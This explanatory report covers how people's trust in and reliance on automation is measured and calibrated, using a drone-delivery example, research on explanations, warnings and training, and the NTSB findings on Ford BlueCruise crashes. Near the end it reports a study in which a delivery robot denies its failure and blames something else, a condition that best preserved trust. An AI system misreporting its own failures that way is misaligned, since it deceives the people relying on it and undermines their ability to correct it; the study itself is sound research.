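Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. A questionnaire about trust alone can therefore fail to distinguish between operators who rely on automation to different degrees. For example, if two drone supervisors both rate their trust in the drones at 60 out of 100, a new recruit who rates their own judgement at 40 will tend to accept the drones' proposals, while a veteran who rates theirs at 80 will tend to override them.

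The two measures also differ in scope, since a questionnaire usually covers the drones in general while each decision concerns one lawn. The company therefore needs both.

### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong proposal, and *underreliance* means rejecting a correct one. Suppose for one month the company sends the supervisor all 670 approaches the monitor flagged, and its staff inspect every site afterwards.

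| Site | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 72 | 108 | 180 |
| Safe | 441 | 49 | 490 |
| Total | 513 | 157 | 670 |

Overreliance is 72/180, or 40 percent, and underreliance is 49/490, or 10 percent.

The overall agreement rate hides both kinds of error. The supervisor accepted 77 percent of the proposals, and 73 percent of all proposals were right, so trust appears closely matched to performance. But a supervisor who accepted 77 percent of the sites at random would have the same agreement rate, while accepting about 138 unsafe sites and rejecting about 115 safe ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same objection to agreement rates in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on reliance, eight of which reported such rates.

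The company also has to inspect the sites the supervisor rejected. Overreliance eventually causes accidents, but underreliance only leaves parcels undelivered, and without an inspection the company won't learn that the lawn was safe.

These measurements change when the drone should ask for help. The company's original rule assumed rates of 10 and 5 percent. With the measured rates of 40 and 10 percent, asking has an expected cost of 4 + 210*p*, where *p* is the probability that the site is unsafe. Asking then has the lowest expected cost only when *p* is between about 1.4 and 7.6 percent, compared with 0.7 and 25 percent under the original rule. When the monitor flags a site in the classifier's most confident group, *p* is about 8 percent, so the drone should now abort instead of asking.

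The supervisor might have accepted some of those sites anyway, so the 40 percent does not show how much the drone influenced the decisions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the machine's advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore record a decision both before and after the advice.

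Suppose the supervisor first judges the 180 unsafe sites without seeing the drone's proposals, rejecting 130 and accepting 50. After seeing the proposals, the supervisor changes 22 of the rejections to acceptances. *Relative self-reliance*, a measure that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of correct first decisions that a person keeps after receiving wrong advice, here 108 of 130, or 83 percent. Only 22 of the 72 wrong acceptances come from following the drone. The supervisor made the other 50 before seeing the proposals, and a sharper picture would probably prevent more of those than a warning against trusting the drone too much.

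### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell right proposals from wrong ones from how willing they are to accept any proposal. The supervisor looks at a picture of each proposed site and forms an impression of how safe it is. Safe sites seem safer on average, but the impressions of safe and unsafe sites overlap, and the supervisor accepts every site that seems safer than some cut-off. The basic version of the theory assumes that the impressions of safe and unsafe sites follow bell curves of the same width.

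Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to people who receive advice from AI. They use the share of right proposals that people accept (here 0.90) and the share of wrong ones (0.40). The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

Sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5

Bias: *c* = −½ × (*z*(0.90) + *z*(0.40)) = −½ × (1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.5

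A sensitivity of 1.5 means that the supervisor's average impressions of safe and unsafe sites are 1.5 standard deviations apart. If shown one safe and one unsafe site, this supervisor would pick the safe one about 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The bias of −0.5 means that the cut-off is half a standard deviation from the midpoint between the two averages, in the direction that makes the supervisor accept more sites. The minus sign is a convention that depends on which response counts as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts a caught error as the hit, which would give the same supervisor a bias of +0.5.

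With the same sensitivity and no bias, the supervisor would accept about 40 unsafe sites instead of 72 but reject about 108 safe ones instead of 49. The best cut-off depends on the stakes, however, and may not be the unbiased one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes. An unsafe landing costs the company 500 and an aborted delivery costs 20, so the supervisor's decisions cost 39,140 over the month. Rejecting every flagged site would cost 13,400. The best cut-off for this supervisor would reject nearly all the unsafe sites and about three-quarters of the safe ones, and would cost about 12,100.

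People can also be biased towards rejecting an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and kept their own 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejecting the AI's answer.

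If a supervisor catches all five unsafe sites in a short trial, the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. To correct for this, researchers commonly add half a case to the number of hits and one to the number of unsafe sites, which turns 5/5 into 5.5/6, or 92 percent. They correct the false alarm rate in the same way.

### Estimating trust as it changes

A supervisor's trust may change several times in one shift, and supervisors can't fill in a questionnaire after every landing. Some researchers therefore treat trust as a hidden quantity and estimate it from events they can observe.

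An early example is OPTIMo, which Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes for people who supervise a robot and sometimes take over. The hidden state is the person's level of trust. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), the inputs are whether the robot performed its task well, whether the person intervened, whether they reported a rise or fall in trust, and any rating they gave from 0 to 1. The output is a probability for each level of trust, which the model updates by Bayes' rule:

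new probability ∝ probability of the person's action at that level of trust × previous probability

The previous probability already accounts for the robot's latest performance. Suppose a drone supervisor is equally likely to have high or low trust, and overrides 5 percent of proposals when trust is high and 30 percent when it is low. After one override, the probability of high trust falls from 50 to 14 percent. In this simple version, it would fall just as far if the supervisor had overridden the proposal after spotting a washing line, which would show good judgement rather than distrust.

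OPTIMo fits a separate model to each person, and Xu reports that it predicted trust more accurately than several earlier models. In the thesis, Xu uses these estimates to help robots regain trust.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) model how trust changes over time by inferring a hidden trust state from whether people let a delivery robot drive itself. Their estimates track the trust people report.

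Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Their model updates trust, *T*, at each step *k*:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *A* × *T*(*k*) + *B* × *P*(*k*) + *G*

The input *P* is how fast the robots have recently found survivors compared with their average so far. The output is how widely the supervisor spreads the robots out. *A*, *B* and *G* take different values depending on whether performance is above or below average, so trust can fall faster than it rises. About a third of the supervisors showed this pattern, 8 percent showed the opposite, and most of the rest responded fairly evenly.

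The researchers fitted the models on one session and tested them on the next. Separate models for the three groups had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone. For the two smaller groups, the group models also outperformed models fitted to each individual, probably because one session contains too little data about one person. Oddly, in the model for the group that lost trust quickly, better performance slightly lowered trust, so these supervisors may have been reacting to something other than the rate of finding survivors.

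Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, predict reliance as well as trust. Their model estimates a driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload from whether the car is in a construction zone, using a simple equation like the one above for each. Each driver has a personal threshold for each of the three. The model predicts that the driver has the automation switched on if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. A car could use such estimates to give drivers more time to take over when their trust is far above their threshold.

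The model matched more than 80 percent of the moment-to-moment reliance of 13 out of 16 drivers in a simulator. For three of those 13, it did so by predicting that the driver would never switch. Jeevanandam and Jain then took the seven drivers the model described best, fitted it to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second. Accuracy was above 80 percent for four drivers but 67, 41 and 36 percent for the others. These results are promising for some drivers, but the estimate is too unreliable for a car to use it alone to decide how much warning to give. Other researchers have gone further by having robots plan their actions around estimated trust, as in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018).

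### What a sound study needs

The automation in Jeevanandam and Jain's simulator never made a mistake, though the drivers did not know this. Every takeover was therefore unnecessary, and the experiment could not reveal overreliance. A study of overreliance has to include enough real errors. To estimate a rate of 40 percent to within 10 percentage points, the drone company needs about 90 unsafe sites, which means about 4,500 ordinary approaches. A higher share of unsafe sites would require fewer approaches but might make supervisors more watchful than they are at work. A better plan is to mix recordings of past unsafe sites into normal shifts, with the landing command disconnected.

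Participants should also use the system repeatedly. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, so a single session would have missed most of the change. The drivers had read about the system's limits in the manual but tended to forget the ones they never encountered while driving. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that about a third of studies measured trust only once.

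Participants should be people trained for the job, with something to lose if they judge badly. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers recruited online. Their results may not apply to a supervisor who has judged thousands of lawns. Researchers also have to measure how well the system performs under trial conditions, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement.

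Finally, a study of an intervention needs a comparison group that works without it. Suppose the company tests the caption "flat grass, no people nearby" by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its supervisors and showing both halves the same 670 flagged sites. Without the caption, a typical supervisor accepts 72 unsafe sites and rejects 49 safe ones. With it, a typical supervisor accepts 92 unsafe sites and rejects 29 safe ones. That is 549 correct decisions in either case, and the group with the caption may well report more trust. Sensitivity is about 1.5 in both groups, but the bias towards accepting is 0.8 with the caption and 0.5 without it. The caption therefore leads a typical supervisor to accept 20 more unsafe sites without improving their ability to tell safe sites from unsafe ones.

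## Keeping reliance in line with what the system can do

The caption "flat grass, no people nearby" made the drone company's supervisors accept more sites, both safe and unsafe. To improve their decisions, the company has to show them information that distinguishes safe sites from unsafe ones, or get them to examine the picture more closely. Designers have tried confidence displays, statements of a system's limits, explanations, warnings, required checks, training and monitoring of the user. Each has helped in some experiments but can also backfire.

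### Showing confidence

McGuirl and Sarter argued for confidence displays in 2006 because a pilot who knows only how reliable a system is overall cannot decide whether to follow it in a particular case. They had 30 instructor pilots fly approaches in a simulator with a neural-network aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a constantly updated display of its confidence. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

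In 2013 Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow, with a display of the car's uncertainty for some of them. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when they needed to, trusted the car less, and spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is reasonable if the display is accurate, but it leaves the driver poorly prepared to take over if the display shows low uncertainty when the car is making a mistake.

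An AI system's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. When the people and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers would have been little better than chance.

Suppose the drone company's display shows the risk at each flagged site, which is about 8 percent in group A, where the classifier is most confident, 53 percent in group B and 75 percent in group C. The supervisor now rejects every flagged site in groups B and C and judges those in group A as before. Overreliance falls from 40 to 8 percent, while underreliance rises from 10 to 27 percent. The supervisor's sensitivity, which the caption left unchanged, rises from about 1.5 to 2.0. The monthly cost of the decisions falls from 39,140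 to about 13,150. Rejecting every flagged site would cost 13,400, so nearly all the saving comes from rejecting groups B and C.

### Stating strengths and weaknesses

A company can also tell people in advance what its system does well and badly. In 2018 Khastgir and colleagues tested this on 56 people in a driving simulator, using a high-capability and a low-capability automated system. Trust in both systems rose when people learned what each could and could not do, but it ended up at about the same level for both, despite the difference in capability.

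People can act on a limit more easily if they can recognise when it applies. The warning "The detector often misses lines thinner than 3 millimetres" gives the drone supervisor a reason to look for clothes posts at the edge of the lawn, while "Performance may vary" gives them nothing to look for. Drivers tend to forget limits they read about in the manual but never meet on the road, so the company should show this reminder beside a picture that shows posts, as well as in the training course.

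### Explanations that persuade

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared explanations with probabilities. They gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each, which involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. One of five groups worked alone. The other four saw an AI's answer to each puzzle, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four. One of these four groups also got a fluent explanation from a language model, and another saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer.

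People who saw the explanation recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI's errors (13 of 80), meaning they rejected its wrong answer and found the right one. Those who saw the probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent (30 of 80). Each group had 20 people, and each person faced four errors.

The first version of the paper reported a highly significant difference in recovery between the conditions. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives a *p*-value of .055. If the kinds of support were equally good, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 5.5 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Cohen and colleagues also dropped their broad claim that explanations impair recovery and now conclude that no single kind of support was consistently best.

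Their second experiment helps explain the change. Another 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right six times out of ten.

| Support, with the AI's answer | Recovery from AI errors, puzzles (%) | Recovery from AI errors, logic questions (%) | Overall accuracy, logic questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 16.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
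| Probability of each answer | 37.5 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

A student can compare an explanation of a written argument directly with the argument, but has to translate a verbal description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less informative for the logic questions, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. The two experiments differed in several other ways, so Cohen and colleagues cannot isolate the cause.

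In these tasks, the students did not have to drive or fly a vehicle while they read, and a wrong answer cost them a small payment. The results are a reason to test an explanation on the drone company's supervisors before adopting it, but they don't show how those supervisors will respond.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read explanations from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

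### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations added after the fact are the wrong way to keep reliance in line with what a system can do. An accurate account of a large network is too complicated for most users to follow, and an account simple enough to follow leaves out or distorts what the network did. The explanations users understand are therefore likely to give them a false sense of understanding. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify a system's outputs instead, much as doctors relied on paracetamol for decades because trials showed that it worked, without fully knowing how.

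They cite research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, and another study in which people trusted empty "placebo" explanations about as much as real ones. They also cite an experiment in which a biased AI with explanations reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 9.1 percentage points. This result is weaker support than it looks, because accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the biased AI gave no explanation. The explanations failed to solve the problem but did not cause it.

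In other experiments, explanations helped. In the trivia contest, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that explaining a system's uncertainty can help by drawing attention to inconsistencies in its output. In the tests of CW-Net, the robotaxi display of named concepts, people became better at predicting what the car would do.

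In the successful cases, the explanation gave people something they could check against other evidence with less effort than solving the problem themselves. A trivia player can check whether a clue is in the question, and a safety driver can see that there is no stopped vehicle ahead. The drone's caption about flat grass is true of many unsafe lawns, so the full-resolution picture with the suspected line marked is a better explanation.

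A checkable explanation helps only if people check it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people open the sources an AI cites. People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. Gor and colleagues found that players trusted explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

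Certification would not replace such explanations, because a supervisor can't tell from an overall success rate whether one particular lawn is safe.

### When the driving is right and the explanation is wrong

An explanation can also make people trust a machine too little. For *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Kirsh and two colleagues showed 232 people short videos of a simulated automated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person saw each of their scenes three times. The car drove the same way, and correctly, each time, but the explanation changed. In one example, the accurate explanation was that the car was braking for a pedestrian. The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third gave the wrong action as well, a merge to the right.

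| Average response | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car in this situation (%) | 37 | 24 | 16 |

People were right to be less satisfied with a wrong explanation. But their confidence in the driving also fell, from 5.16 to 2.84, although the driving had not changed, so their trust matched the car's actual performance less closely. Confidence fell more when the announced action would have caused an accident, even though the car never took that action.

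The viewers' reaction was still understandable. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have poor perception, and that could matter at the next crossing. A wrong explanation should lower trust in the driving only if explanation errors and driving errors tend to occur together, which a company can check. Suppose the drone's captions are wrong at 500 of the month's 10,000 sites. If 10 of those 500 are unsafe, the rate is 2 percent, the same as for all sites, so a wrong caption is no reason to trust the landing less. If 50 are unsafe, the supervisor should be more careful after a wrong caption.

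The study measured the opinions of mostly young participants after they watched videos of 10 to 30 seconds, and none of them had to take control of a car. Seeing the same drive three times may also have drawn their attention to the errors. Even so, adding unreliable explanations to a good driving system could lead passengers to take over when letting the car drive would be safer.

### Warnings when trust seems too high

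A warning can respond to the person's behaviour instead of the machine's state. Okamura and Yamada tested this online in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. They could leave the inspection to the drone or do it themselves, and the drone became less reliable in some weather. When someone kept choosing the automatic inspection although it was probably worse than their own, the software displayed a cue to reconsider. Simple cues significantly improved people's choices when they overtrusted the drone. The participants were not professional drone operators, and the software needed good estimates of how well both the drone and the person would do.

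The drone company could use a cruder trigger and have the software send a reminder whenever a supervisor accepts 20 flagged sites in a row. About 27 percent of the sites its monitor flags are unsafe, so the chance that all 20 are safe is 0.73^20, or about 1 in 500. The supervisor has almost certainly accepted an unsafe site, and the software can send the reminder without identifying which one.

People learn to ignore warnings that come too often. In experiments Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automatic alert. False alarms made people less responsive to the alert. When the alert missed failures, people watched the instruments themselves and had less attention for their other tasks. A year later, in an experiment with a tracking task, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms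 did more harm than misses, because they also made people less willing to rely on the system when it was silent.

Even so, a missed washing line is worse than a false alarm, so the drone company can make its weak alarms less intrusive but should not simply silence them. For example, a doubtful detection might put a yellow outline on the picture, and only a strong one would sound a tone.

Du and colleagues found in 2019 that passengers trusted an automated car more when it explained an action before taking it than when it explained afterwards. More trust isn't necessarily better calibrated trust, but an explanation given beforehand at least gives a person time to object. *What Did My Car Say?* describes an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues in which people drove most safely when the car announced both what it was doing and why, although they preferred to hear only why.

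A car should give a message when it could change what the person does and there is still time to act. "Sensors blocked by snow, take over within ten seconds" meets this test, but "Slowing for traffic" usually doesn't if the driver can see the traffic, though it may reassure a passenger in the back. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 90 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and the driver then needs more distance to brake, so a warning about a stopped vehicle has to come while that vehicle is still well over 90 metres away.

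### Required checks before acceptance

To get people to think about an AI's suggestion, designers can add a step before showing it. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people who had to replace ingredients in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

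At the drone company, a "decide first" rule could prevent at most 22 of the supervisor's 72 wrong acceptances. In those 22, the supervisor first made the correct decision, then abandoned it after seeing the drone's proposal.

People can also become reluctant to change a decision once they have made it. The trivia teams had to answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. When one system's suggestion matched a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5 percent of the time. For the drone supervisor, a second model that often makes the same mistakes as a person would be a poor choice for a second opinion.

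At 20 seconds each, checking the month's 670 flagged sites takes nearly four hours, while checking all 10,000 would take about 56. Supervisors under that sort of time pressure will soon tick a box labelled "I have inspected the site" without inspecting it. Marking the clearest landing spot on the picture is harder to do without looking, and the company can compare the supervisor's mark with the drone's own choice.

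### Training that includes failures

People who have only seen a machine succeed have little reason to check it. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid fail on rare occasions, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant information before accepting later diagnoses.

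The drone company would need recordings for such training because washing lines are rare. The supervisor handles 670 flagged sites a month, and perhaps nine have one. In an hour, a recruit could work through 30 recorded washing lines, more than the supervisor would see in three months. The company should include good landings as well, or the recruit may learn to reject everything. It should also reveal the outcome after each decision. The trivia teams, who learned the answers as they played, reduced their error rate from 28 to 18 percent over successive rounds.

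Training on a few kinds of failure may not help with others, and its effect can fade during months of uneventful work. Airports counter this fading by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners keep seeing them. The drone company could do the same with recordings of unsafe sites, as long as the system never sends a supervisor's answer about a recording to a real drone.

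Telling people about a system's limits is a weak way to keep their reliance in line with what it can do. In 2018 Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it, and many had expected the car to handle it.

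### Monitoring the driver: the Ford BlueCruise crashes

The last safeguard is to monitor the person and respond when their attention drifts. Early systems inferred attention from pressure on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of it. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Ford's BlueCruise instead tracks the driver's eyes and head with a camera on the steering column. The system steers, accelerates and brakes on mapped highways, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

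Two crashes in 2024 exposed weaknesses in this arrangement, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On the night of February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling through San Antonio, Texas, at about 120 kilometres per hour with BlueCruise on. The car ahead swerved round a Honda that had stopped in the lane, but the Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E was travelling at about 117 kilometres per hour through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 72. It hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a stopped Toyota, killing both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

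Both cars had automatic emergency braking, but it probably could not handle stationary vehicles at night and at highway speed. Ford had also designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 miles per hour (105 kilometres per hour), because its engineers feared that the software would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake for no reason. This reduced false alarms but left the driver to catch a deadly kind of error, and the owner's manual did not state the limit.

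In the San Antonio crash, the driver was probably following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He looked away from the road for four of the last five seconds, but never for more than 1.6 seconds at a time. BlueCruise issued a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so the monitor classified him as attentive until the impact. Under this rule, a driver could look away about 96 percent of the time without a warning.

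He had received two warnings earlier, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Investigators calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Each warning made him look back at the road, but not for long enough.

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds. A picture from its camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there, the monitor consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

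Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings.

| Driver's behaviour | BlueCruise in the crashed cars | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | No warning if each lasts under 5 seconds | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| A glance back at the road | 0.2 seconds resets the timer | 2 seconds needed to reset it |
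| A phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It inferred this from the drivers' behaviour, since nobody had measured their trust. The inference is stronger for San Antonio, where the driver was sober and had time to react. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, may have used cannabis and was speeding, so it is hard to tell how much of her failure to react came from relying on the automation.

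On March 31, 2026, the board recommended that Ford's driver monitors add up short distractions, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time their warnings to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to stop drivers from setting excessive speeds. It asked the US Department of Transportation for general design guidelines. It urged the regulator NHTSA to require all new cars with such automation to have better monitors, record how the automation was working, and automatically report crashes to the manufacturer. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post in an online forum. The board cannot enforce its recommendations.

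Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor. It promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that version 1.4 and later already require emergency braking to be on. But the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would have happened even with the updated version, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise at the time.

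The absence of "equipment failures" is compatible with the board's findings, because the monitor worked as Ford had designed it. The two crashes also don't show how dangerous BlueCruise is overall. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have now covered more than a billion hands-free miles with it. A fair comparison would need crash counts for those miles and for similar miles that people drove themselves, but the board concluded that the national crash reports are probably incomplete.

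Ford's next version will also handle motorway junctions and merges under the driver's supervision, Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*. A more capable system gives drivers fewer reminders that they are needed. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a newer system than with an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system steered for longer without interruption.

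A better camera would catch more distraction, but it would not have flagged the drivers in Victor's experiment, who were looking straight at the obstacle. Designers can also leave people part of the job. The NTSB cites research on systems that let the driver share the steering. With these systems, the car wanders a little more within its lane and drivers stay more engaged, but only while their hands are on the wheel. The drone company could have its supervisor choose between two or three landing spots instead of approving one. This takes a little longer, but choosing requires the supervisor to look at the garden.

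## After an error: repairing trust and checking the correction

A supervisor who has trusted the drones too much for months may trust them too little the day after a crash. The drone company can try to win back that trust with an apology or an explanation, but neither makes the drones safer. To make them safer, the company has to find the fault, correct it and check that the correction works.

### How trust falls and recovers

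Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite experiments by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure. People easily forgive minor failures, but regain only part of their trust after a failure that ruins the task or endangers someone. In another study they cite, logistics workers came to trust a planning system more, even though it kept making errors, as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions.

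The kind of failure may matter too. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the score changed after the first video.

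| What the robot did | Video ended with the failure | Robot then completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no error | – | +1.31 |

Only about 30 people saw each video, and the differences between the failures narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence. If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because people lost far more confidence in the robot when it clumsily pushed the bottle, which does no damage, than when it threw away somebody's thermos. Of those who saw the thermos go into the bin, 42 percent thought the robot had succeeded. People might likewise lose less trust in a drone that lands smoothly in the wrong garden than in one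 that wobbles on its way into the right one.

Everyone then watched the robot succeed twice, and people again regarded it as reliable, whichever failure they had seen. That was reasonable in this game. With no other information, a fair estimate of a robot's success rate after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After one failure the estimate is 1/3, so the coin is the better bet, but two successes then raise it to 3/5, which makes the robot the better bet.

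Later successes are much weaker evidence of a fix when the error is rare. The drone's classifier misses a washing line about once in 1,000 approaches. After a drone hits one, there is about a 90 percent chance that the classifier won't miss a line in the next 100 approaches, even if it hasn't improved. The supervisor's trust may recover over those 100 landings, although they are almost no evidence that the drones have become better at avoiding washing lines.

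Tabatabaei and colleagues found that ratings of a robot's trustworthiness and intelligence fell less when it repeated the same failure than when its failures varied. They had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a robot arm, which they set up to fail during the second, fourth and sixth. The arm froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one. Some participants saw the same failure three times, while others saw one of each.

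This reaction makes sense for a puzzle, because people can anticipate a familiar failure and work around it. But a recurring failure also means that nobody has corrected its cause. After a third collision with a washing line, the supervisor should trust the drones less near washing lines, even if the accident has become familiar.

### Apologies, promises, explanations and denials

The puzzle robot also reacted to its failures in different ways. Sometimes it carried on without comment. Sometimes it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. At other times it named the failure and apologised, and if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also corrected the mistake. People consistently rated a robot higher if it acknowledged its failure, even vaguely. Both kinds of acknowledgement included an apology, so the experiment cannot separate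 the effect of acknowledging the failure from that of apologising.

Mangalindan and colleagues compared four kinds of message in their experiment with delivery robots. For each of 60 simulated hospital deliveries, participants either let a robot go by itself or steered it by remote control. After a failed delivery, the robot gave a short explanation ("I mixed up the room numbers"), a longer one that included a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else. The researchers then used a model to estimate how likely each message was to preserve high trust or restore low trust.

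| What happened | High trust stayed high (%) | Low trust became high (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then denial | 88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74 | 10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67 | 4 |
| Successful delivery | 100 | 21 |

Long explanations were best at repairing low trust, and denials were best at preventing a loss of trust. But a successful delivery was twice as likely as the best message to restore trust. The estimates are also rough, because the 16 participants made 960 deliveries in total and the robots failed a quarter of the time, so each message can have followed only about 60 failures. The gap between 10 and 4 percent may reflect only a few cases.

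Esterwood and Robert got a different result for denials in *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), in which people worked with a robot that failed them repeatedly. No strategy fully restored how trustworthy people found the robot. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well by the end, and denials consistently did worst. The results may differ because Mangalindan and colleagues gave the robot a new name for every delivery, so nobody heard the same robot keep denying responsibility.

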